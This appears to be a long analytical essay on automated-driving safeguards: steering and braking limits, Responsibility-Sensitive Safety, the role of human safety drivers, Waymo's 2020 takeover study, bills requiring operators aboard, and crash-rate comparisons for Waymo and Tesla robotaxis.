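comma.ai's documentation says that its steering limits translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways. Simple mechanics gives a similar answer. A car that starts straight and accelerates sideways at a constant rate a moves a distance

y = ½·a·t²

in time t. At 3 m/s² it moves 1 m in √(2/3), or 0.82 seconds. That assumes the sideways acceleration reaches its limit instantly. If it builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s², by which time the car has moved only 0.18 m but is already drifting at 0.9 m/s. It covers the remaining 0.82 m in another 0.5 seconds, for a total of 1.1 seconds. comma.ai's figure lies between the two results.

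A car usually has less than a metre between its side and the edge of the lane. For example, a 1.9 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side.

| Sideways limit | Time to leave the lane, limit reached at once | Time to leave the lane, jerk of 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |

The driver has to act sooner than this, because the car keeps drifting for a while after the driver starts to steer back. To keep the car in its lane, a driver who steers back at 3 m/s² must begin within 0.5 seconds in the first case and 0.8 seconds in the second. If the driver begins after 1.5 seconds, the time assumed earlier for braking, the car is already 2.2 to 3.4 m off course, most of the way into the next lane.

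Tighter limits restrict ordinary driving much more than they help. The time grows only with the square root of the reduction, so halving the limit from 3 to 1.5 m/s² adds at most 0.3 seconds. At 130 km/h, the same halving doubles the radius of the tightest bend the system can follow, from about 435 m to about 870 m. According to BMW's manual, the driver must steer as well in tighter bends. That may help keep the driver's hands on the wheel, but it also means the system helps least in the bends that are hardest to steer.

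A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² leaves its lane just as quickly at 30 mph as at 70 mph, so a speed cap gives the driver no extra time to respond to this fault.

The limits therefore presuppose a driver who is watching the road and preferably holding the wheel. A driver reading a message has almost no chance of responding in half a second. The UN rules on driver monitoring don't solve this problem, because Regulation 171 requires a system to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and a car with a steering fault would leave its lane in a fraction of that time. Monitoring can discourage long periods of inattention, but the steering limit has to cope with whatever the driver is doing when the fault occurs. According to comma.ai, driver alertness is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use, and the same is true of the limits.

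### When a limit blocks the right action

A fixed limit restricts correct commands as well as wrong ones. Limiting how hard the automation can brake softens false braking, but also braking for a real obstacle. A steering limit that slows a wrong swerve can also prevent one that would have saved someone's life.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested two braking limits in a real car running openpilot's cruise-control algorithm. They drove it towards a vehicle that had stopped at a red light, once with a tight limit and once with a looser one. The car stopped by itself with the looser limit, but with the tight limit it could not slow down in time, and the driver had to take over at 10 m/s (22 mph), when the gap was already unsafe. The comparison clearly shows how a tight braking limit can force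 the driver to intervene, but it covers only one scenario and does not measure how often drivers meet it.

The same researchers recorded a wave of congestion on a motorway that forced two cars from about 55 mph to a standstill within ten seconds. The human driver in the second car braked at up to 5 m/s², nearly double the limits they had inferred for cruise-control systems in three production cars. They doubt that a system with such limits could have stopped safely. From their own experience, they add that some systems are likely to switch off in this kind of emergency, leaving the driver very little time to take over.

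A longer following distance solves only part of the problem. If the two cars are again travelling at 30 m/s, the automated car may be the one behind when the front car brakes at 7 m/s² for a good reason. The automated car responds instantly but can brake at only 3.5 m/s². With a two-second gap (60 m), it still hits the stopped car at about 12 mph. With a 0.8-second gap, the shortest that ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018) permits in steady driving, it hits the front car with a speed difference of 29 mph. The standard doesn't require the system to react to stationary objects.

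A jerk limit delays braking further. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* simulates a cruise control that brakes at up to 3 m/s² with a jerk of 1.5 m/s³, so it needs two seconds to reach full braking. From 71 km/h, the car travels about 37 m in that time and loses only 11 km/h.

Limits can also disturb the traffic behind. A line of cars is string stable if each car damps the speed changes of the one ahead, and unstable if each car amplifies them into a stop-and-go wave. Zhou and colleagues show that a cruise control that is string stable in theory can amplify speed changes once it reaches its acceleration or braking limit. When the car ahead speeds up sharply, the limited car falls behind and then has to go faster than the car ahead to close the gap. When the car ahead slows sharply, the limited car gets too close and has to drop below that car's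 speed. In their simulations of mixed lines of cars, this produced several waves of congestion and some dangerously small gaps.

Steering limits raise the same difficulty on a bend that tightens, where a car may have to exceed its permitted sideways acceleration to stay in its lane. In February 2020 the United Kingdom proposed an exception to Regulation 79 for this case, according to *UN R79* (2020) on GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of regulatory documents. The regulators could not agree. A year later the Netherlands opposed a revised proposal from AVERE, a European association for electric transport, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs.

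### Emergency channels and variable limits

Supporters of limits reply that the limits should apply to routine driving, while a separate system handles emergencies. Regulation 171 takes this approach. It requires every car with a Level 2 system to also have automatic emergency braking, which the Level 2 system must not suppress. It also lets the Level 2 system brake harder when safety requires it. The Uber test car in Tempe operated without automatic emergency braking. Uber limited the software's braking and jerk and relied on the safety driver to brake in emergencies.

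Emergency steering is harder to permit, because a swerve can put the car in front of somebody else. Regulation 79 allows it as a separate function, which may start only when it detects a risk of collision and must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It must also keep the car within the lane markings. Where there is no marking on one side, it may move the car at most 0.75 m in that direction. These conditions limit how far a false alarm can move the car, but they also rule out changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

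A separate emergency system works only if it detects the danger. If it uses the same camera as the driving software, low sun can blind both. Adding an independent radar reduces that risk but causes more false alarms if either sensor can trigger the brakes.

Limits can also vary with circumstances. Steering is the clearest case, since the same turn of the front wheels has a far greater effect at high speed. In a car with 2.7 m between its axles, turning the front wheels by about 4.6 degrees at 10 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², but at 30 m/s it takes only 0.5 degrees. A fixed limit on the steering angle would be either too loose on a motorway or too tight in a car park, so engineers have to tighten it as the car speeds up.

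The case for tighter braking limits at high speed is weaker, because higher speed makes both false braking and failing to brake for a blocked road more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues suspect that manufacturers chose these limits for comfort, and they argue that the practice needs more justification. Emergency braking can make up for a tight limit if it starts early enough.

Regulation 171 also allows a car to accelerate sideways at more than 3 m/s² in some circumstances, for example to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. The car must show the driver that the situation is coming or under way, stay controllable, and travel no faster than the speed limit it has identified. No warning about the driver's inattention may be active, which ties the looser limit to evidence that the driver is paying attention. These provisions come from the original text, in force since September 2024. The UN adopted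 a further series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A more ambitious reply is to replace the fixed limit with a rule about distance to other road users. Regulation 79 already contains a simple rule of this kind, which requires the system to check before a lane change that a car approaching from behind in the next lane would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second away. If the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other car 130 km/h, the other car must be at least 43 m behind.

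Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed in 2017, extends this idea to driving in general. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. When the gap is larger than d, the software may drive as it likes. When the gap becomes too small, the car must respond by braking at b_min or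 harder.

The formula shows how much more following distance a car needs when its braking is limited. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 7 m/s².

| Braking the rear car can rely on | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | 88 m | 2.9 s |
| 5 m/s² | 47 m | 1.6 s |
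| 7 m/s² | 20 m | 0.7 s |

A company can therefore keep a gentle braking limit if its cars leave a large enough gap. In dense traffic, though, other drivers will pull into an 88 m gap, and the car will have to drop back again and again.

Critics doubt that a car can get accurate values for the formula. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, who worked for Mobileye's parent company Intel, point out that braking depends on the tyres, the slope and the road surface, which may change halfway through a stop. If the rear car assumes it can brake at 7 m/s² and a wet road allows only 5 m/s², it needs more than twice the gap it has left to the car in front. Assuming the worst value for every input would be safer, but the gaps could then be too large for the car to be practical.

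They also found that the original formula can miss a collision partway through braking, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. In the earlier example of false braking, the front car brakes at 3.5 m/s², and the driver behind brakes at 7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds. If the rear car doesn't accelerate during the response time, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, since the rear car needs less room to stop. But the gap shrinks by 8 m before the speeds match, so a driver following 5 m behind would hit the front car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast extended the formula to cover such cases.

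RSS is also a model of responsibility. A car that follows its rules should never cause a collision if the model's assumptions hold, but it can still be in one that somebody else causes. Like any check that relies on perception, RSS fails when the software misses a pedestrian. If the software detects a pedestrian who is not there, RSS can trigger hard braking. A fixed limit on braking would at least give the driver behind more time to react.

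## The case for a human safety driver

A speed cap or steering limit makes the software's mistakes less harmful, but someone or something still has to notice them. A safety driver sees the street directly and can brake for a pedestrian the software has failed to recognise.

A human safety driver matters most for failures that nobody foresaw, because engineers can write a limit or a backup function only for a problem they have thought of. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had a programmed response to collisions, but it was the wrong one for a woman trapped underneath. A driver can also clear a stranded car from a junction, which no dynamics limit can do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company suspended its service (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about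 autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*).

A safety driver can also avoid a crash that braking would only soften. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a night-time encounter near Phoenix with a car coming the wrong way in the Waymo vehicle's lane. The safety driver took over. According to Waymo's simulation, the software would have braked the vehicle to a complete stop, and the other car would have hit it at 29 mph. A speed cap would not have helped, because the Waymo vehicle would already have been stationary, so avoiding the crash required someone to steer out of the way.

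Finally, a safety driver lets a company test at the speeds it plans to operate at. Waymo's area around Phoenix included roads with limits of up to 45 mph, and its engineers would have learned little from a car capped at 25 mph about how other drivers behave around one moving at the speed of traffic. But the safety driver has the least time to intervene at these higher speeds, only about half a second at 45 mph in the earlier example of a pedestrian 40 m ahead.

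### The comparison with learner drivers

Brad Templeton, who advised Google's self-driving car project in its early years, compares a safety driver to a driving instructor. On his blog, Brad Ideas, he points out that society lets unskilled teenagers onto public roads with an adult beside them, because they soon learn all they can in a car park. Many instructors have a second brake pedal, and Templeton remembers his own instructor using it when he swerved away from a passing car.

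Teaching an automated car has a wider benefit than teaching a teenager, because a correction to the software improves every car in the fleet. But developers have billions to spend, so the public can expect them to use a safer way of learning if one exists. Templeton argues that supervising a car is also harder than teaching a teenager, because it goes on for so long and because attention becomes harder to sustain as the car improves.

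He considers the alternatives and finds them useful but insufficient. In shadow driving, a person drives a car with the full set of sensors, and engineers later check what the software would have done with the same data. Once the software would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Simulators can continue from that point, but he wrote in 2018 that they reproduced radar and laser sensors poorly. They have improved since then, but he also argued that few people would trust a car with no record on real roads, which is still true.

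Templeton considers a test acceptable if the car and its safety driver together are no more dangerous than an ordinary driver, who has a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. In 2018, Uber's test cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles, while Waymo had once reported needing it every 80,000 miles. If every missed error caused a police-reported crash, Uber's safety drivers could miss no more than one error in 38,000, while Waymo's could miss one in six. Most missed errors cause no crash, so both requirements are too strict, but the comparison still shows that safety drivers must be much more reliable when the system is immature.

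The calculation also assumes that the person is no more likely to be inattentive when the car makes an error than at other times. Templeton thinks this is roughly right, since a complicated street may confuse the software but also tends to keep the person alert. He makes an exception for a "valley of danger", where the software is good enough to make people complacent but not good enough to drive unsupervised.

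### Waymo's 2020 study and the 62% figure

The best-known numbers on what safety drivers achieve come from a paper by Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo. The paper covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a safety driver, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. To estimate how the software would have performed alone, they used counterfactual simulation, replaying each takeover in software as if the person had not intervened.

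1. They gave the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data to the version of the software that was driving at the time, and simulated what it would have done next.
2. They compared the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users and looked for overlaps.
3. Where paths overlapped, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a modelled one, because a real driver might have braked or swerved.
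4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car had hit.

In the simulation, 29 takeovers led to contact, less than 0.1% of the total. The safety drivers must therefore have taken over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Only a tiny fraction of those takeovers had anything to do with safety.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
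|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The later statement that the human prevented 62% of crashes comes from dividing the 29 simulated contacts by the total of 47.

Even the arithmetic in that statement is slightly wrong. In two of the 29 cases, the car still made contact after the safety driver took over, and Schwall and colleagues scored each event by its simulated outcome, which was worse. One of the 18 actual contacts happened with nobody at the wheel. When a safety driver was aboard, takeovers therefore prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%.

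Most of the 47 contacts were too minor to call crashes. Waymo expected no injury to anyone in 30 of them. Eight were violent enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated. None would have been likely to cause severe injuries, but Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to show how often severe crashes happen.

The 62% simulated share combines two very different results. When another vehicle crossed or turned, 14 of the 15 contacts happened only in simulation. But 14 of the 16 rear-end contacts really happened, almost always because another driver hit the back of a Waymo car that was stopped or slowing, which a safety driver can do little about. Without the rear-end contacts, the simulated share rises to 87%.

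Waymo's simulations could overstate or understate how many crashes the safety drivers prevented, because the model gave each road user a single fixed response, whereas real people vary. In some of the simulated contacts, the other driver might have reacted faster and avoided the collision. Where the simulation showed no contact, the takeover might still have prevented a crash with somebody who was looking at a phone.

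The study only weakly supports the argument about unforeseen failures. In nearly all of the contacts, including the eight most serious, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. The safety drivers were mostly handling other people's errors better than the 2019 software did, and seldom correcting the car's own faults. Later software should leave safety drivers fewer such contacts to prevent.

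In one of the simulated crashes, an articulated lorry failed to halt at a stop sign, and the software braked from 44 mph to 31 mph before the impact. A car doing 25 mph could have stopped in the same distance, so a 25 mph speed cap would have prevented that crash too, provided the software began braking at the same point.

### What a serious programme requires

Waymo's results came from safety drivers whom the company chose for their good driving records, trained in defensive driving and the particular system, and educated about fatigue. Schwall and colleagues warn that the results do not predict how ordinary drivers would perform, so the 62% figure does not apply to driver assistance.

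Even at Waymo, safety drivers prevented only one contact for every 226,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, one person would have to supervise for about 9,000 hours, or four and a half working years, to prevent a single contact, probably a minor one. A testing programme therefore has to keep people ready to intervene through thousands of uneventful hours.

The easiest thing to regulate is who can be a safety driver. California's first testing rules, in force from 2014, excluded people who had held a licence for less than three years, had recently caused an injury crash or had a drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. They also required practice in recovering from hazardous situations. SAE J3018, the engineering society's guidance for testing prototypes on public roads, covers how safety drivers are trained and how tests are run, but it is voluntary. The United Kingdom's code of practice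 is less strict about location, allowing a driver or operator to be inside or outside the vehicle if they are ready, able and willing to take control.

Good training for safety drivers includes deliberate faults. On a closed track, an instructor can have the software steer or brake wrongly without warning and see whether the trainee notices in time and then keeps control of the car. Koopman and Osyk ask developers to show that their safety drivers can do both. Templeton wants companies to measure how often their safety drivers miss an error. To show with 95% confidence that a crew misses fewer than one error in 1,000, a company would need to stage about 3,000 errors without a single miss.

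A second crew member leaves the safety driver free to watch the road. Templeton adds that having company makes the work less boring, and that the second person can keep watch for a couple of seconds while the driver looks away or shifts in the seat. A second person roughly doubles labour costs, and Uber had cut its crews from two people to one before the Tempe crash.

Safety drivers need shorter shifts than ordinary drivers. US federal rules let a lorry driver drive for up to 11 hours in a shift, but that limit is for people who steer and brake throughout. Someone who only watches has less to keep them awake, so a company should rotate its crews well before they feel tired.

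The safety driver should have no other task, and the company has to check that the driver is not doing anything else. Waymo had strict rules on phones and continually monitored its staff for drowsiness. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can detect a person who is awake but looking down, but it cannot show whether someone facing the road is paying attention to it. Templeton also suggests a separate collision-warning system that sounds an alarm in the cabin, but he sees a risk that people will rely on the alarm and look away.

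### Bills that would keep a person aboard

Regulators usually treat the safety driver as temporary. California requires 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At Waymo's 2019 rate, a safety driver would prevent on average about 0.2 contacts in 50,000 miles. Driving that minimum distance therefore cannot show that the software no longer needs the person, so the state has to rely on other evidence that companies submit, such as the safety case mentioned in Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment While Imposing Significant* (2026).

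The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry and delivery drivers, want the law to require a person aboard automated vehicles even after testing ends. Several legislators have proposed this requirement since 2023.

| Proposal | Vehicles | Person required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) and AB 2286 (2024) | Over 10,000 pounds | Human operator | The governor vetoed both |
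| California AB 33 (2025) | Deliveries to homes and businesses | Operator trained to drive and shut off the vehicle | Passed the Assembly, stalled in the Senate |
| Massachusetts S.2393 and H.3669 (2025) | Vehicles carrying passengers or goods | Operator able to monitor and intervene | Both went to study orders in 2026 |
| Minneapolis ordinance (2026) | Self-driving cars | Licensed driver with immediate access to steering, brakes and accelerator | The council approved it, and the mayor vetoed it |

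These bills require much less than a serious testing programme does. Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3669* calls for a physically present person with "the ability to monitor the performance of the vehicle", but has no provisions on a second crew member, shift length or attention monitoring. AB 33 requires training and the right licence for the vehicle, but does not prescribe those other measures. A company could therefore comply with either bill by assigning one person to a long shift, even if that person became bored.

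Supporters of human safety drivers cite both safety and jobs. *AB 33* (2025), a legislative analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, quotes the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, on collisions, sudden stops that block traffic and interference at emergency scenes. She also says that up to 3 million transport jobs are at risk. Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* quotes Jack Maier, a UPS driver, who knows that a child may follow a ball into the street. He also described finding a man who had collapsed from an overdose and calling for help. Another driver, who transports patients, pointed to his first-aid training.

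Maier's example of the ball concerns preventing crashes, and it applies to a safety driver who is paying attention. The other two examples concern services that a driver provides besides driving. They are good reasons to have an employee aboard a vehicle for disabled passengers, but they have little bearing on whether a parcel van needs a person to supervise its software. The employment argument would remain even if the software became far safer than any human driver. AB 33 asked the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to report on both safety and employment by 2031 or later, and to recommend whether to keep the requirement.

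Opponents reply that requiring an employee in every vehicle removes the reason for automating. Rogelberg reports that Waymo called the Minneapolis proposal a "de facto ban". The company has about 4,000 driverless vehicles. If each ran for 16 hours a day, a monitor in every one would take some 11,000 full-time staff, whereas Waymo had roughly 70 remote assistants on duty at a time in February 2026. Opponents also cite Waymo's crash record without a monitor aboard. If those vehicles crash less often than human drivers, a rule that keeps them off the road could lead to more deaths.

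The California DMV's April 2025 proposal would instead have barred heavy automated trucks from most streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, where other people behave less predictably, according to the Senate analysis. This would have protected pedestrians by keeping the heaviest vehicles away from them, without depending on anyone's attention. But it would also have ruled out most deliveries to the door.

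AB 33 passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 in May 2025. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 33* (2025), and it lapsed when the two-year session ended. On 5 August 2026, while the bill was still stalled, Teamsters California sued the DMV over the rules that allow driverless heavy trucks. Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) reports the union's claim that the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the union used to adapt to new technology and has now chosen an "obstructionist" course.

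In Massachusetts, the House bill went to a study order in April 2026 and the Senate bill in July, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025). A study order usually ends a bill's chances for the session. In Minneapolis, the council approved its ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey announced his veto the next day. An override attempt failed 7–5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters plan another attempt, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

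Unions have had more success at stopping laws that would allow driverless vehicles. In 2026 the Teamsters helped defeat such bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. The Massachusetts governor dropped a similar provision from an economic development bill after labour leaders objected, according to Wilkins' *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (2026). Waymo's cars in Boston that August had a person in the driver's seat, as a photograph in Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026) shows.

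In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 1246, which would require remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a California driving licence, and would regulate how many vehicles each may cover, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Such rules could help when a car is stranded or a fire crew needs one moved, but they would not protect a pedestrian the software has failed to detect.

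## The case for removing the human once the automation is proven

Those who favor removing the safety driver argue that both safeguards compensate for immature software and become less valuable as its errors become rarer. Once a car crashes much less often than human drivers do, they say, a human backup adds wages and another person who could get hurt, while a low speed cap mostly makes trips longer. Some also see a double standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

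The argument for removing the human depends on what counts as proof. Waymo has by far the longest record of rider-only operation, meaning automated driving with no employee in the vehicle.

### Waymo's rider-only record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety hub, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

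| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Luck cannot explain the gap between three serious crashes and 58, even though three is a small number. If Waymo's true rate implied nine such crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%.

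Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, counts them regardless of who was at fault, and compares them with a human benchmark.

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have higher crash rates.
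3. It counts the vehicles in crashes, since an average US crash involves 1.8 of them. Dividing the number of crashes by everybody's mileage would make human drivers look safer than they are next to a single company's fleet.
4. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. The other human rates get no such correction.

Without the last step, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

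Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) titled *Rise of the machines*, read the federal crash reports and identified the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

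The estimated benefit depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 because they average over the whole urban area and don't correct for unreported crashes. They also exclude Waymo's most trivial injury reports. By their figures, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate, compared with 90% lower on the hub. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but both methods show a large one.

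Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody aboard. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that a similar share of the company's California mileage is driven empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

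The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for deciding whether a robotaxi improves on the traffic it joins, but beating it doesn't show that the car drives as well as a careful person. Nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A reduction in deaths is even harder to show. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet with half the risk would have about three, a difference that could easily be chance, so Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. It instead cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

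### The roads and speeds behind the record

The comparison covers surface streets only, and many of those are slow. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less and none on roads with a limit above 45 mph. For human drivers the shares were 8% and 20%, with the limit unknown for a quarter of the crashes. These are shares of crashes, not miles, but they suggest that Waymo's routes kept its cars slower than average traffic. Waymo also designs its cars to obey the speed limit. Its record is therefore good evidence about driving without a human, but much weaker evidence about doing so without limits on speed.

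Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), and its cars soon showed a new weakness in handling freeway work zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into work zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and public freeway rides returned to Phoenix on 29 July.

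Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that nobody was hurt. But an attentive safety driver would probably have read the signs, and the robotaxis' excellent record on city streets had not revealed the problem.

### What a person or a lower cap could still add

On surface streets, a safety driver has little left to prevent. Supervising 271 million miles at an average of 25 mph would take about 5,400 working years. A driver who prevented every injury crash would prevent one every 30 working years on average, and a serious-injury crash every 1,800.

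A real person would do much worse than that. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS data another driver usually ran into the Waymo car. Waymo now does best at intersections, where safety drivers made the most difference in 2019. It had 15 injury crashes there, compared with an expected 404.

The argument against a low speed cap is weaker than the argument against a safety driver. In January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, causing minor injuries, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. If the car braked at 7 m/s², this took 0.7 seconds, so a safety driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would not have reached the pedal before the impact. But a car that began braking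 at the same point from below about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. Better software does not shorten the braking distance, so a low limit near schools remains useful even for a car that reacts faster than any person.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla opened its Austin service in the summer of 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*). A monitor was aboard for nearly all of those miles, because Tesla didn't start removing monitors until 22 January.

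Electrek concluded from slightly earlier figures that the robotaxis crashed nine times as often as human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. But the human figure appears to count crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them, and correcting it to one per 300,000 miles reduces the multiple to between five and six. Companies must also report minor contacts that most drivers would never report to the police, which also makes the comparison unfair.

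Teoh and colleagues' data for Austin give a fairer range for Tesla's crash rate relative to that of human drivers. Human drivers there have 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets, while Tesla has 17.5 reported crashes of any kind. Tesla's rate is five times the human rate if all its crashes were serious enough for a police report, and about the same if only 22% were, the share Teoh and colleagues found across all companies. Tesla's true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just before Tesla's first reports.

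Many of the crashes were minor. Of the five newest in January, one involved a bus and a stationary Tesla, three happened at 1 to 4 mph, and one happened at 17 mph. Other drivers probably caused some of the 14 crashes, but Tesla redacted its descriptions of the 2025 crashes, so outsiders cannot tell which.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids relying on what people tell the police. In the same federal database, Waymo's driverless cars had about 7 reported crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, even though a looser reporting threshold should have inflated that number. Tesla's rate with monitors was more than twice as high. The two fleets drove in different places, and NHTSA warns against using its reports to rank companies, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (June 2026). The gap still suggests that the monitors did not make up for weaker software.

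### After the monitors left

Tesla's fully driverless cars had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. That is one crash every 83,000 miles, a lower rate than with human monitors aboard, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and Tesla had also changed its software in the meantime. Motorhead emphasizes that crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Without monthly mileage, we can't tell whether this reflects a worsening safety record or a growing fleet.

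Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had eight reported crashes by November (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars, and four involved cars with a human supervisor and manual controls. Tesla has not published how far each group drove, so the even split is not evidence for or against the value of a supervisor.

The Waymo and Tesla records show only that a human aboard does not make weak automation safe and that strong automation can be safe without one. They don't isolate the effect of the human, because the companies also differ in their sensors, software, cities and years of experience. That would require crash rates for the same software on the same streets with and without a safety driver. Teoh and colleagues found 25 police-reportable crashes in Waymo cars under supervision, but Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless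 cars.

### What remains when nobody is aboard

Removing the human leaves several other safeguards in place. Waymo's freeway recall added one by changing the software to slow the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone. This dynamics limit responds to the software's uncertainty, but it has no effect if the software does not detect a possible work zone.

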